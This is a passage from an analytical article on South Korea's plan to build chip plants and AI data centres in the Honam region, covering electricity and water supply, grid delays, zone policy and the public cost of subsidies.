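Jeong Yong-hoon, a nuclear engineer at the university KAIST, reached the same total in July and put yearly consumption at 348 terawatt-hours, or 58 per cent of everything South Korea generated in 2025, according to 박 (2026), in *반도체·AI에 발전량 58% 더 필요"…전문가들 "전력대책 시급*. The figure is 39.7 gigawatts multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year, so it assumes that every plant and data centre exists and draws its full capacity day and night. At an average of 70 per cent of capacity, consumption would be 243 terawatt-hours, or 41 per cent of 2025 generation.

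Even the lower figure is an enormous amount of power for South Korea to add within about a decade. Jeong expects a nuclear plant started now to be ready between 2032 and 2035, and says a shortage of gas turbines will delay gas plants too. He spoke at an event hosted by a PPP lawmaker who opposes the Gwangju plan, but the calculation uses the government's own numbers. Demand could also be lower, because Samsung and SK hynix will add chip plants only as fast as they can sell chips, and many data centres on the list may never open.

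### What Honam and Chungcheong can supply

Honam has nuclear reactors, more solar power than it can use at midday and plenty of offshore wind. Kim Sung-whan said the region had until now sent its electricity to the capital because it lacked local customers, and that the chip plants would change this.

In July, the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie compared electricity demand and generating capacity in the southwest, iNews24 reported. Peak demand in the region is 11.8 gigawatts and would reach 19.1 gigawatts with the chip and data centre cluster complete. Under present plans, the region would have 16.8 gigawatts of effective generating capacity in 2030.

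19.1 − 16.8 = 2.3 gigawatts short

The gap would probably appear later than 2030, because the companies will not have four plants running by then. If the chip plants drew only 3 of their 6.3 gigawatts, the peak would be 15.8 gigawatts and the region would have 1 gigawatt to spare. That margin would disappear if Honam got much more than a gigawatt of new data centres. The city of Gwangju has also talked of nine chip plants instead of four, which would need about 14 gigawatts at the same rate per plant.

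Wood Mackenzie blamed transmission more than generation. Many new solar farms in the southwest can't connect because the lines are full. To close the gap with solar power alone, the region would have to build 19.5 gigawatts in five years, or 3.9 a year, but it built less than 0.7 in 2025. The consultancy thought the most realistic option was to keep reactors at the Hanbit nuclear plant running for another ten years, which would preserve about 2 gigawatts. The original 40-year licences of the plant's two oldest reactors ran out in December 2025 and September 2026.

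Chungcheong is harder to assess because the government does not seem to have published a separate power figure for its projects there. In 2023, South Chungcheong generated about twice as much electricity as it used, mostly from coal, while North Chungcheong generated about a tenth of what it used. SK hynix's Cheongju plants are in North Chungcheong, so their power has to come from elsewhere. The existing site already has much of the power and water it needs, which was one reason SK hynix chose to expand there. The government wants to close the country's coal plants by 2040, which would shrink South Chungcheong's surplus unless other power sources replace them.

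Kim Chul-hyun of the Korea Energy Economics Institute, a state research body, said in April that the country had enough electricity in total but had trouble getting it to the capital region. He therefore opposed giving data centres elsewhere "excessive privileges". The June announcement added the Gwangju plants and most of the data centre plan, so his view that total supply is sufficient may need revising. His point about transmission still holds, and it favours building near the power plants.

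### Lines that take twenty years

KEPCO has said that a 345-kilovolt line takes about 13 years on average. The worst case is in Chungcheong, where KEPCO began planning a line of about 45 kilometres in 2003, from Dangjin, on the coast, to the industrial district of Tangjeong in Asan. It meant to finish the line in 2012, but residents and the city of Dangjin disputed the route and how much of it should go underground. KEPCO completed the line in April 2025.

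The most bitter dispute was at Miryang in Yeongnam, where elderly farmers tried for years to stop a 765-kilovolt line and two residents killed themselves. KEPCO finished the line in 2014 with thousands of police guarding the work. Opposition now extends to cities. In August 2024 Hanam, just east of Seoul, refused to let KEPCO expand a substation, a decision KEPCO overturned on appeal that December. Communities in Honam and Chungcheong are also resisting new lines that would carry power north to Yongin. Many of them object mainly to living beside pylons that benefit factories elsewhere.

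Permits were a large part of the problem in Hanam. The disputes at Dangjin and Miryang were about land, health and fairness, and a deadline for officials would not have settled them. Since September 2025, a special act on the national grid has bundled the permits for major lines and raised compensation for people near them. The zone law would add little unless it offered something to the communities along a line, which are usually outside the zone.

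Building the chip plants in Honam should reduce the need for power lines to the north, because more of the region's electricity would be used there. Wood Mackenzie expects this to affect the plan for an undersea cable up the west coast. But the Yongin cluster still needs 15 gigawatts, so the two clusters may compete for the same electricity.

KEPCO is trying to avoid new disputes in Gwangju by keeping the lines short. On 12 August it signed an agreement with the ministry, the city, Samsung and SK hynix to supply about 3 gigawatts from 2029, iNews24 reported. KEPCO would run a branch from a nearby line and build a substation inside the complex. It hopes to sign a second agreement for another 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and will look first at routes along main roads and riverbanks, according to 황 (2026), in *한전, 호남 반도체 산단 전력망 연내 6GW 확정 추진⋯용인도 내년 완료*. Even with an agreement, 황 notes, the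 completion date will depend on permits and on when the companies build.

A lack of money could also slow KEPCO. Park Chan-kook, a professor at Hankuk University of Foreign Studies, said at a seminar in September that the grid needed about 70 trillion won more by 2038, while KEPCO owed over 200 trillion. He added that data centres sign contracts for 10 to 20 years, but lines and power plants last 30 to 50. If KEPCO builds for a customer who leaves, everyone else pays the remaining cost. The science ministry's Jang Ki-cheol said at the same seminar that data centres can't be built without power, but that excess lines would stand idle.

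A data centre can also disrupt the grid after it connects. In July 2024, a line fault in northern Virginia made about 60 data centres switch to their own generators at once, leaving the grid with a surplus of 1,500 megawatts. South Korea has no detailed technical standards, known as a *grid code*, for large data centres. *AIDC 세액공제, 반도체 수준으로 높여야* (홍, 2026) reported calls on 4 December to write one.

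### Industrial complexes on renewable power

The zone bills' special renewable energy sites would be industrial complexes that run on solar and wind power. Their purpose is partly commercial, because foreign customers such as Apple ask suppliers to use clean power. Factories and data centres would be next to the generators, so less power would have to be sent over long distances.

This suits Honam, where solar farms are waiting for a connection. Solar power can't supply a chip plant by itself, because the plant runs all night. By a rough calculation, the four Gwangju plants would use up to 55 terawatt-hours a year (6.3 gigawatts times 8,760 hours). A gigawatt of solar panels in South Korea produces about 1.3 terawatt-hours a year, so the plants would need about 42 gigawatts of panels. The country had roughly 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Offshore wind produces more than twice as much per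 gigawatt, but it takes longer to build. Both need batteries or other power plants for calm nights.

Renewable complexes are more promising for smaller factories and for data centres that can move some of their computing to sunny hours. Operators can pause the training of AI models more easily than a service that answers users' questions.

Electricity prices could also encourage companies to move to the regions. In August the government proposed lowering industrial prices in the south by up to 18 won per kilowatt-hour. Data centres would not benefit, because they pay the general rate, not the industrial rate. The government promised them a separate rate by the end of the year, but had not published its design by late September, according to 서 (2026), in *AI 데이터센터 전용요금제 '감감무소식'…1원 차이에 연 87억6000만원*. Each additional won per kilowatt-hour would cost a one-gigawatt data centre 8.76 billion won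 a year.

### Water for four chip plants

Chipmakers wash silicon wafers in very pure water. The Gwangju complex would need 650,000 tonnes of water a day, while the entire city uses less than 500,000, iNews24 reported. The climate ministry published its sources the day after the announcement, and 김 (2026), in *서남권 800조 반도체 5년내 조성?*, lists them:

| Source | Tonnes a day |
|---|---|
| Dongbok dam | 300,000 |
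| Juam and Jangheung dams | 150,000 |
| Boseong River dam | 100,000 |
| Naju dam | 100,000 |
| **Total** | **650,000** |

The total exactly matches the demand. Only the water from Juam and Jangheung is described as spare. The government would have to raise the Dongbok dam, and the other two now serve mainly power generation and farming. Kim Sung-whan points out that the region's seven dams can supply 3.37 million tonnes a day for all purposes, so the complex would take about a fifth. The ministry says it could find about 1.06 million tonnes of extra water a day (김, 2026, *정부, ‘호남 반도체 산단’ 용수 확보 세부방안 공개…“동복댐 30만톤·장흥댐 10만톤 등 확보*). That would leave 410,000 tonnes in reserve.

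President Lee dismissed fears of a water shortage two days before the announcement. According to the Electronic Times, he wrote that Honam had as much water as Yeongnam or the capital region, but that the state had managed it for farming for decades. This may be right for an average year, but Gwangju came close to rationing in the drought of 2022 and 2023, when the Dongbok reservoir fell below 20 per cent of its capacity. The plan relies on the same reservoir for almost half the new supply.

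The National Assembly Research Service, which advises lawmakers, doubted in September that the dams could supply the complex reliably, Segye Ilbo reported. It also wanted the government to settle the conflict between the Yeongsan and Seomjin river basins, since water for Gwangju would come partly from dams in the Seomjin basin. Yeoju's dispute with SK hynix over the Yongin pipeline suggests that a settlement could take a year or more and cost money. In 2025 the environment ministry forecast a national shortage of 740 million tonnes of household and industrial water a year, according to *호남 반도체에 800조 투자…하루 65만t 용수 확보가 성패* (이, 2026). That is about 2 million tonnes a day, and the forecast predates the Gwangju plan.

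Treated sewage would help most in a drought, because a city keeps producing it when the reservoirs are low. The government is considering taking 300,000 tonnes a day from Gwangju's largest sewage works. SK hynix already uses treated sewage in Cheongju, though only 29,400 tonnes a day. The companies would have to clean it further before using it on wafers, which costs more than taking river water. The figure of 650,000 tonnes excludes the data centres, which may need water for cooling, depending on their design.

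### When power and water will be ready

| Need | Government's answer | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 gigawatts for the Gwangju plants | From 2029 | A branch line and a substation |
| Second 3 gigawatts | After the first stage, no firm date | An agreement, a 345-kilovolt line and a substation |
| 8.4 gigawatts for data centres | "On time", with the first centres opening from 2029 | Site-by-site connections, and new lines for the largest |
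| 650,000 tonnes of water a day | "On time" for the companies' schedules | A higher Dongbok dam, pipelines and agreement on sharing water |

The date for the first 3 gigawatts is the firmest, because KEPCO has a signed agreement and a short route. That much power would be enough for a first plant, and probably a second. The government and the city want production to start in mid-2030, according to iNews24, so KEPCO could be a year late without delaying it.

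The schedule for water is less certain. 이데일리 reported in August that the exemption from the feasibility study covers the dam and the main pipeline. In Yongin, officials began designing the water supply for Samsung's complex about two years after announcing the project. They now expect to deliver the first 310,000 tonnes a day in May 2029, six years and two months after the announcement and 20 months earlier than first planned. At the same pace, Gwangju would get its first water in August 2032.

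The outlook for the first plant is probably better. If the four plants use equal amounts of water, each needs about 160,000 tonnes a day, and the Juam and Jangheung dams could supply nearly all of that from their spare water. Officials would need a pipeline by 2030 but not a higher dam. The later plants depend on the higher dam, the second power line and the towns along both, and the government has set no firm date for any of these.

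## Would zones attract new investment, and at what public cost?

The state will have to start paying for pipelines and power lines in Gwangju years before Samsung or SK hynix opens a plant there, and the companies can still change their minds. At a parliamentary audit on 6 October, Seo Ji-young of the PPP asked the industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, whether they could stay out if they found the infrastructure inadequate. Kim said yes, according to 박 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 김정관 "호남 반도체, 인프라 안되면 기업 투자 안 해도 돼*. The public therefore risks paying for infrastructure to serve plants that are never built. Whether that risk is reasonable depends on how much investment the spending attracts that would not have come anyway.

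### New investment and moved investment

A plant in a zone is not always a gain, because the company might have built it without the zone, perhaps somewhere else.

| Without the zone, the company would have built | Effect on the zone's region | Effect on South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| The same plant in the same place | None | The state has wasted its support |
| In another struggling region | Gains a plant | No extra investment, and the other region loses |
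| In the Seoul region | Gains a plant | No extra investment, but a better balance |
| Abroad, or not at all | Gains a plant | Gains a plant |

Only the last row would count as a success if growth were the sole aim, but regional policy also aims to move investment to places that need it more. If a company builds a 10 trillion won plant in Gwangju instead of Pyeongtaek, South Korea gets no extra investment. But Gwangju gets jobs and tax revenue that it needs more than Pyeongtaek does, and fewer people compete for housing near Seoul. The plant can also use solar power that the crowded transmission lines cannot carry north.

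The government could reasonably pay something to have a plant built in Gwangju instead of Pyeongtaek, though less than for a plant that would otherwise have gone abroad. Pyeongtaek loses much of what Gwangju gains, and the plant may run less efficiently far from its suppliers. A plant that moves from Daegu to Gwangju neither adds to investment in the country nor shifts it away from the Seoul area. Such moves are more likely if every region has a zone, because the regions will bid against each other.

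The presidential office treats the Gwangju plants as additional to those planned for Yongin. On 29 June it said all ten Yongin chip plants would go ahead, iNews24 reported. In October Kim Jung-kwan said that finding water for more plants in the capital region would be practically impossible once Yongin was complete. If both statements are right, Samsung and SK hynix would otherwise have built the Gwangju plants abroad, in another Korean region or not at all.

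The companies will build only as much capacity as they need for the chips they can sell. A plant that opens in Gwangju in 2031 could therefore delay the last plants in Yongin by years without anyone announcing a cancellation. Part of the investment in Gwangju would then have moved from Yongin rather than being new. The dates of the later Yongin plants will be the best indication of whether this has happened.

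### What earlier Korean zones achieved

In June Lee Byung-heon, a business professor at Kwangwoon University, counted 19 research and development zones, more than 40 regulation-free zones and 55 opportunity development zones. In a column for Financial News, Lee argued that South Korea needed a new kind of zone because the existing ones offered too little support to attract companies. The same record could also mean that zones have little effect, however generous the support. Counting the investment inside the zones cannot show which explanation is right.

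The free economic zones have the longest record. The first three, in Incheon, around Busan and around Gwangyang, date from 2003 and offered similar tax relief. Incheon, which is in the capital region and has the country's main airport, has attracted well over half of the foreign investment in all the zones. Many sites elsewhere never got a developer, and in August 2014 the government cancelled about a fifth of the total zone area for this reason, including districts in South Chungcheong. The comparison is rough, but the legal advantages were much the same everywhere, so Incheon's location probably mattered more than its zone status. That is discouraging for a law meant to draw companies away from Seoul.

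Regulation-free zones exist to test products, so investment is a less suitable measure of their success. Officials often cite Pohang, a steel city in North Gyeongsang, which became a zone for recycling electric-car batteries in 2019. The country had no clear rules for that business, and about six months later the builder GS Engineering & Construction agreed to invest 100 billion won in a recycling plant there. The exemption probably helped attract that plant. Accounts of Pohang's success also include much larger plants owned by EcoPro, a battery-materials company, but EcoPro chose the city before the zone existed, so counting all of this investment would overstate the zone's effect.

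The same problem is more serious for opportunity development zones. By November 2024 the government had approved zones in 14 cities and provinces and reported about 74 trillion won of planned investment. In many cases, local governments had built their applications around companies that already intended to invest. Some of those companies may still have been waiting for the tax relief, which exempts new businesses from corporate tax for five years and halves it for two more.

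In 2021 Moon Yoon-sang of the Korea Development Institute, a state think tank, used population and employment data to evaluate a related policy. The government had moved more than 100 public bodies to ten new districts called "innovation cities". The districts grew quickly, and many of the first newcomers came from the capital region. That inflow faded, later arrivals came mostly from nearby towns, and by 2018 more people were leaving for the capital region than coming from it. The government had difficulty keeping people in the districts even though it could order public bodies to move there, which it cannot do with companies.

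Choi Jun-seok of the Korea Institute for Industrial Economics and Trade, another state institute, thinks the country should link and upgrade its existing zones rather than add more. At a National Assembly forum on 2 September, Choi recommended tying the new zones to each region's growth industries, connecting or merging existing ones, and using the megaprojects' investments as anchors, iNews24 reported.

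The zone bills could work as Choi suggests. For instance, a robot zone around Daegu could put the area's existing zones under one set of conditions without designating new land. But the procedure officials described in October does not require this, and a governor may prefer announcing a new zone to merging two old ones.

### Evidence from Britain and the United States

Chiara Criscuolo and colleagues, in *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy* (2019), studied British grants for investment in poorer areas. European Union rules limited the share of a project's cost that a grant could cover. When the rules changed, some areas became eligible for larger grants and others for smaller ones, which let the economists separate the effect of the grants from that of local economic conditions. Raising the maximum share by ten percentage points increased an area's manufacturing employment by about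 10 per cent.

The entire increase came from small firms. Large companies took the money and did no more than they would have done without it. The same could happen with the megaprojects, in which a few very large groups account for most of the investment. However, the South Korean government is considering much larger subsidies, and a big enough subsidy might change even a large company's plans.

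A large plant can help the area that gets it, whatever brought it there. *Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers* (Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti, 2010) compared American counties that won a big new plant with the runners-up for it. Five years after the opening, existing factories in the winning counties were about 12 per cent more productive than those in the losing counties. Factories whose workers or technology were similar to the new plant's gained the most. Gwangju makes cars and home appliances and has a chip-packaging plant, but it has few makers of chip equipment or materials, so its existing companies might gain less at first.

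Patrick Kline and Moretti (2014) studied the whole region served by the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American agency that has built dams, power stations and other infrastructure in a poor part of the South since 1933. Manufacturing there kept growing faster than elsewhere for decades after the federal subsidies ended. Supporters of the Korean zones hope that temporary support will likewise lead to growth that sustains itself.

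But Kline and Moretti estimated that losses in the rest of the country cancelled the gains from clustering factories in the valley. The country as a whole gained because the infrastructure itself made manufacturing more productive. If the same holds in South Korea, the clustering of chip companies will benefit Honam more than the country, and the pipelines and power lines will be worth building only if they raise productivity enough to cover their cost.

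### What the state is offering

The support comes from several sources that overlap, so adding them up would count some of the money twice.

| Measure | Size | Cost to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Growth subsidy | Up to 50% of an anchor company's spending on facilities; 700 billion won in 2027 | The whole grant |
| Tax relief | Rates for the zones not final | Lost revenue for as long as the relief lasts |
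| National Growth Fund | 150 trillion won over five years, for the whole country | Bad loans, losses on shares and any discount on interest |
| Future Response Fund | 162 trillion won, including 104 trillion in reserve | Whatever it spends, which could have gone to other uses |
| Support for the southwestern chip cluster | 6 trillion won from 2027 to 2030 | The whole grant |

President Lee presented the growth subsidy in a budget speech on 2 November (이, 2026, *이 대통령 “지방에 대규모 투자 기업, 설비투자액 최대 50% 지원*). The Assembly passed the budget on 2 December with 700 billion won for the subsidy (박, 2026, *산업부 내년 예산 13.4조 '역대 최대'…반도체·자원안보 강화*). At the full rate of 50%, that would support 1.4 trillion won of investment. Paying the full rate on the 800 trillion won pledged in Gwangju would cost 400 trillion, nearly half of the government's budget proposal for 2027. That is implausible even if spread over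 ten years, so the chipmakers can expect far less than the maximum. A low cap on each project would leave more for smaller suppliers, where the British study suggests the money would have more effect.

Tax relief could be the largest public cost, but most of it does not depend on the zones. Since 2025 large chipmakers have been able to deduct 20 per cent of the cost of qualifying facilities from their tax bills, wherever in the country they build. If all 800 trillion won qualified, the credit would be worth 160 trillion won, but the real amount would be lower because land and many ordinary buildings do not qualify. The credit is due to expire at the end of 2029, before the companies spend most of the money, so the Assembly would have to extend it to cover later spending. The credit may encourage companies to build in Gwangju rather than Texas, but it gives them no reason to choose Gwangju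 over Yongin.

The zones would bring further tax relief. Lee Byung-heon wrote that the government planned to increase existing corporate tax cuts for companies that move to the regions, in proportion to each company's investment, hiring and research. Kim Jung-kwan expects the tax code to include income tax relief for people who work in the zones.

A separate bill from members of both main parties would give tax credits to companies that produce and sell seven strategic products, including semiconductors, in South Korea, according to The Korea Herald. Because the credits would apply anywhere in the country, they would not help the provinces compete with the Seoul region unless lawmakers set a higher rate for production in the provinces.

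The National Growth Fund mostly lends money and buys shares, so its cost is much lower than its size. If it lent a chipmaker 10 trillion won at one percentage point below the market rate, the subsidy would be about 100 billion won a year, plus the risk of default. Financial News reported that the Financial Services Commission, which oversees the fund, included money for it in a 2027 budget proposal of 9.2 trillion won. That proposal is about twice the amount for 2026. The commission has also proposed opening the fund to the space and quantum industries, which would compete with the zones' other industries for the same money.

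The Future Response Fund (미래대응기금) will hold tax revenue from the chip boom beyond what the government had expected. Kang Hoon-sik, the president's chief of staff, announced it on 5 July to help fund the megaprojects and young people's housing and jobs, Financial News reported. Excluding the reserve, about 58 trillion won remains for these and other purposes.

The fund and the chip plants both depend on the memory-chip market. If memory prices fall, tax revenue will shrink just when Samsung and SK hynix have less reason to build, so a large reserve is prudent. On 9 November Park Jeong-ha of the PPP objected to placing a "frontier AI" project in the fund, because a business with 16 trillion won of capital could then operate without the Assembly's oversight, the daily Busan Ilbo reported. The DPK's Lee Yeon-hee replied that the reserve would help to stabilise public finances, but this does not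 address Park's objection about oversight.

### Six trillion won without a feasibility study

The most definite commitment to the Gwangju plants is 6 trillion won, in four yearly payments of 1.5 trillion. It is part of the financial reward for the merger of Gwangju and South Jeolla, so it does not depend on the zone law. The state will pay the money into a fund, and the merged city will plan how to spend it on infrastructure and the local chip industry. A committee under the prime minister must approve the plan, iNews24 reported. Each payment is just under 1 per cent of the region's yearly output, which the industry minister put at 160 trillion won in June, according to Segye Ilbo.

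In August the cabinet exempted this support from the preliminary feasibility study. 서울신문 reported that the cabinet made a similar decision on the cluster's water supply, and that the merged city welcomed it as putting the project on track. The exemption for the 6 trillion won took only two months, and nobody had commissioned a study beforehand, according to 김 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 호남 반도체 '초고속 예타면제' 논란…"6조 산출내역도 없어*.

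At the October audit, Kim Do-eup of the PPP said the government had no breakdown of the 6 trillion won and had treated the air base's move as settled in its application, while talks with the American military were still going on. The government also argued in the application that public support had to keep pace with private investment, although the companies had no firm plans. When Kim asked whether any project of this size had been exempt before, the minister could not remember one, 박 reported.

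The government has exempted at least one larger project, a new airport on Gadeok island, near Busan, estimated to cost about 13.7 trillion won. That 2022 exemption is not a reassuring precedent, because the airport's lead builder withdrew in 2025 after arguing that the construction schedule was too short.

The exemption is easier to defend for the water supply than for the 6 trillion won. Samsung's complex in Yongin will get its first water more than six years after the government announced the complex, so a study of up to a year could well delay the Gwangju plants. The 6 trillion won is general funding for a site that the air force will not clear before 2028, so officials could have paid the first instalment and studied the rest.

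The government must still review the spending plan and adjust the budget based on the result. This type of review (사업계획 적정성 검토) covers a project's size and cost, but not whether the project is worth doing.

Some of the money may also pay for things already in other ministries' budgets. The 1.5 trillion won for 2027 includes 1 trillion for infrastructure, which the industry ministry justified with five items. Four of these, including water, overlapped with other budgets, according to 최 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 산업부 호남반도체 예산 1.5조 중복 편성 '총체적 부실'*. In mid-November, disputes over the cluster and the Future Response Fund were holding up the budget in major committees, 이데일리 reported. The final budget still included the full 1.5 trillion.

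Cho Ji-yeon of the PPP objected to the regional distribution. By Cho's count, Honam would get 49.7 per cent of about 3.05 trillion won in megaproject spending, while the Daegu, Busan, Chungcheong and Gangwon areas would each get less than half a per cent. Nearly half the money is not assigned to any region in these figures, so the final distribution could differ. The total is also much smaller than the 21.3 trillion won that Lee promised the megaprojects for 2027, presumably because Lee included spending by other ministries. Still, people in other regions have reason to ask what a zone would bring them if most of the money assigned to regions goes to Honam.

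### Who approves the spending?

The committee that will approve the city's plan has 16 members from outside the government. According to Cho, the three responsible for industry are the owner of a dessert café, a university president who used to be an orthopaedic surgeon, and a specialist in balanced regional growth. On 9 November Cho read these descriptions to Kim Jung-kwan and asked him to pick out the chip expert. Gwangju and South Jeolla had recommended specialists in chip packaging and testing, batteries and precision optics, among others.

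Kim, who sits on the committee, said the committee would get more experts in the relevant fields. He did not know whether the presidential office had taken part in the selection. Cho called this irresponsible and told him to find out how the three had been chosen and report back to the Assembly.

The committee deals with the merged city's development as a whole, so it has good reason to include people from outside the chip industry. It is harder to see why none of its three industry members knows the chip industry, which will receive 6 trillion won. Adding chip experts would correct this, but it would not settle who is responsible if the money achieves little. The industry ministry pays, the city plans and the committee approves. The ministry said on 2 November that it would respect the city's freedom to spend while checking the projects through the committee. Somebody also needs the authority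 to withhold a payment if Samsung and SK hynix delay building.

### Public money for each won of investment

Estimates of what the Gwangju cluster will cost the state range from 6 trillion won to 94 trillion won. On 10 November, Lee Jong-wook of the PPP cited an estimate of 11 trillion won by the National Assembly Budget Office, which he called conservative, and his party's own estimate of 94 trillion won, Busan Ilbo reported. The party's figure included power projects for the whole country, and the budget minister, Park Hong-keun, called it exaggerated, Newspim reported.

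Park has a point, since a power line that serves many users should not count in full as a subsidy to four chip plants. But 6 trillion is probably too low. The government said in June that it would pay up to 100 per cent of the cost of power, water and other infrastructure (박 and 이, 2026, *메가특구 지정해 규제 풀고 인프라 구축 비용 100% 지원*). Several ministries also have separate budgets for this.

Dividing each estimate by the 800 trillion won of pledges gives the public cost per won pledged. The lowest estimate, 6 trillion won, comes to 7.5 won for every 1,000 won pledged (6 ÷ 800 = 0.0075).

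This assumes that the support causes all the investment, which is unlikely. The American economist Timothy Bartik reviewed 30 studies of business incentives in 2018 and concluded that typical incentives change the location decisions of between 2 and 25 per cent of the companies that receive them. The cost per won of *extra* investment is therefore higher:

| Public cost of the cluster | Per 1,000 won pledged | Per 1,000 won of extra investment, if a quarter is extra | If a tenth is extra |
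|---|---|---|---|
| 6 trillion won | 7.5 won | 30 won | 75 won |
| 11 trillion won | 14 won | 55 won | 138 won |
| 94 trillion won | 118 won | 470 won | 1,175 won |

The third column also gives the cost per 1,000 won invested if the state spends the full amount and the companies build only one of the four plants. The cost would still be modest on the two lower estimates. On the highest, the state would spend nearly half as much as the company. If only a tenth of the company's investment was extra, the state would spend more than that extra amount. None of these figures includes the national tax credit, which could add as much as 200 won per 1,000 invested.

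Rival countries have paid more in direct grants. The United States awarded Samsung about $4.7 billion for chip plants in Texas costing around $37 billion, or about 13 per cent of the cost, and also offers a tax credit. Japan's support for TSMC's first plant in Kumamoto covered roughly 40 per cent of the cost. South Korea's direct support is cheap by comparison, unless the growth subsidy becomes much larger. However, the comparison somewhat favours South Korea, because the American and Japanese grants went to specific plants with construction schedules, while much of the 800 trillion won may never be invested.

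### Would the money be a favour to conglomerates?

Samsung and SK hynix made their pledges on 29 June, nearly four months before the first zone bill. Critics who call the law a favour to conglomerates could take this as proof that the companies would invest without it.

But the companies already had a good idea of what to expect. Lee Byung-heon's column described the planned exemptions, subsidy, funds and tax relief two weeks before the pledges. Kim Jung-kwan said at the October audit that officials had given both companies material on possible sites around the first quarter of the year. The timing therefore can't show whether the promised support affected their decision.

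It would help to know whether the companies or the government first suggested Honam. The industry ministry says the companies did, but Cho said the companies denied having proposed any particular region. Kim agreed with a DPK lawmaker that the companies had chosen the southwest for its water and electricity, without being pressured. If that is right, the site has advantages for them, and they should need less public money to build there. If the government pressed them to go there, the support looks more like compensation than a favour, but the plants may be in the wrong place.

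The charge is weakest for power lines and water pipes, which other companies and residents can use even if the chipmakers leave. It is stronger for grants and tax cuts to companies that are making very large profits from AI memory and can borrow cheaply. Kim denied a report that the government would spend 200 billion won on housing for Samsung and SK hynix employees. The income tax relief he expects would benefit employees of every company in a zone, but the highest earners would save the most unless lawmakers capped the relief.

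Grants, like exemptions, could come with conditions. The United States pays its chip grants in stages, as companies reach agreed milestones. South Korea could release each year's 1.5 trillion won only after Samsung or SK hynix commits to a plant and a starting date. Kim said on 10 November that the companies would settle the plants' layout by the end of the month, which should make such a commitment easier.

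The companies want land, power and water in place before they commit. The government could compromise by building what the first plant needs and waiting for a signed commitment before it pays for what the other three need.
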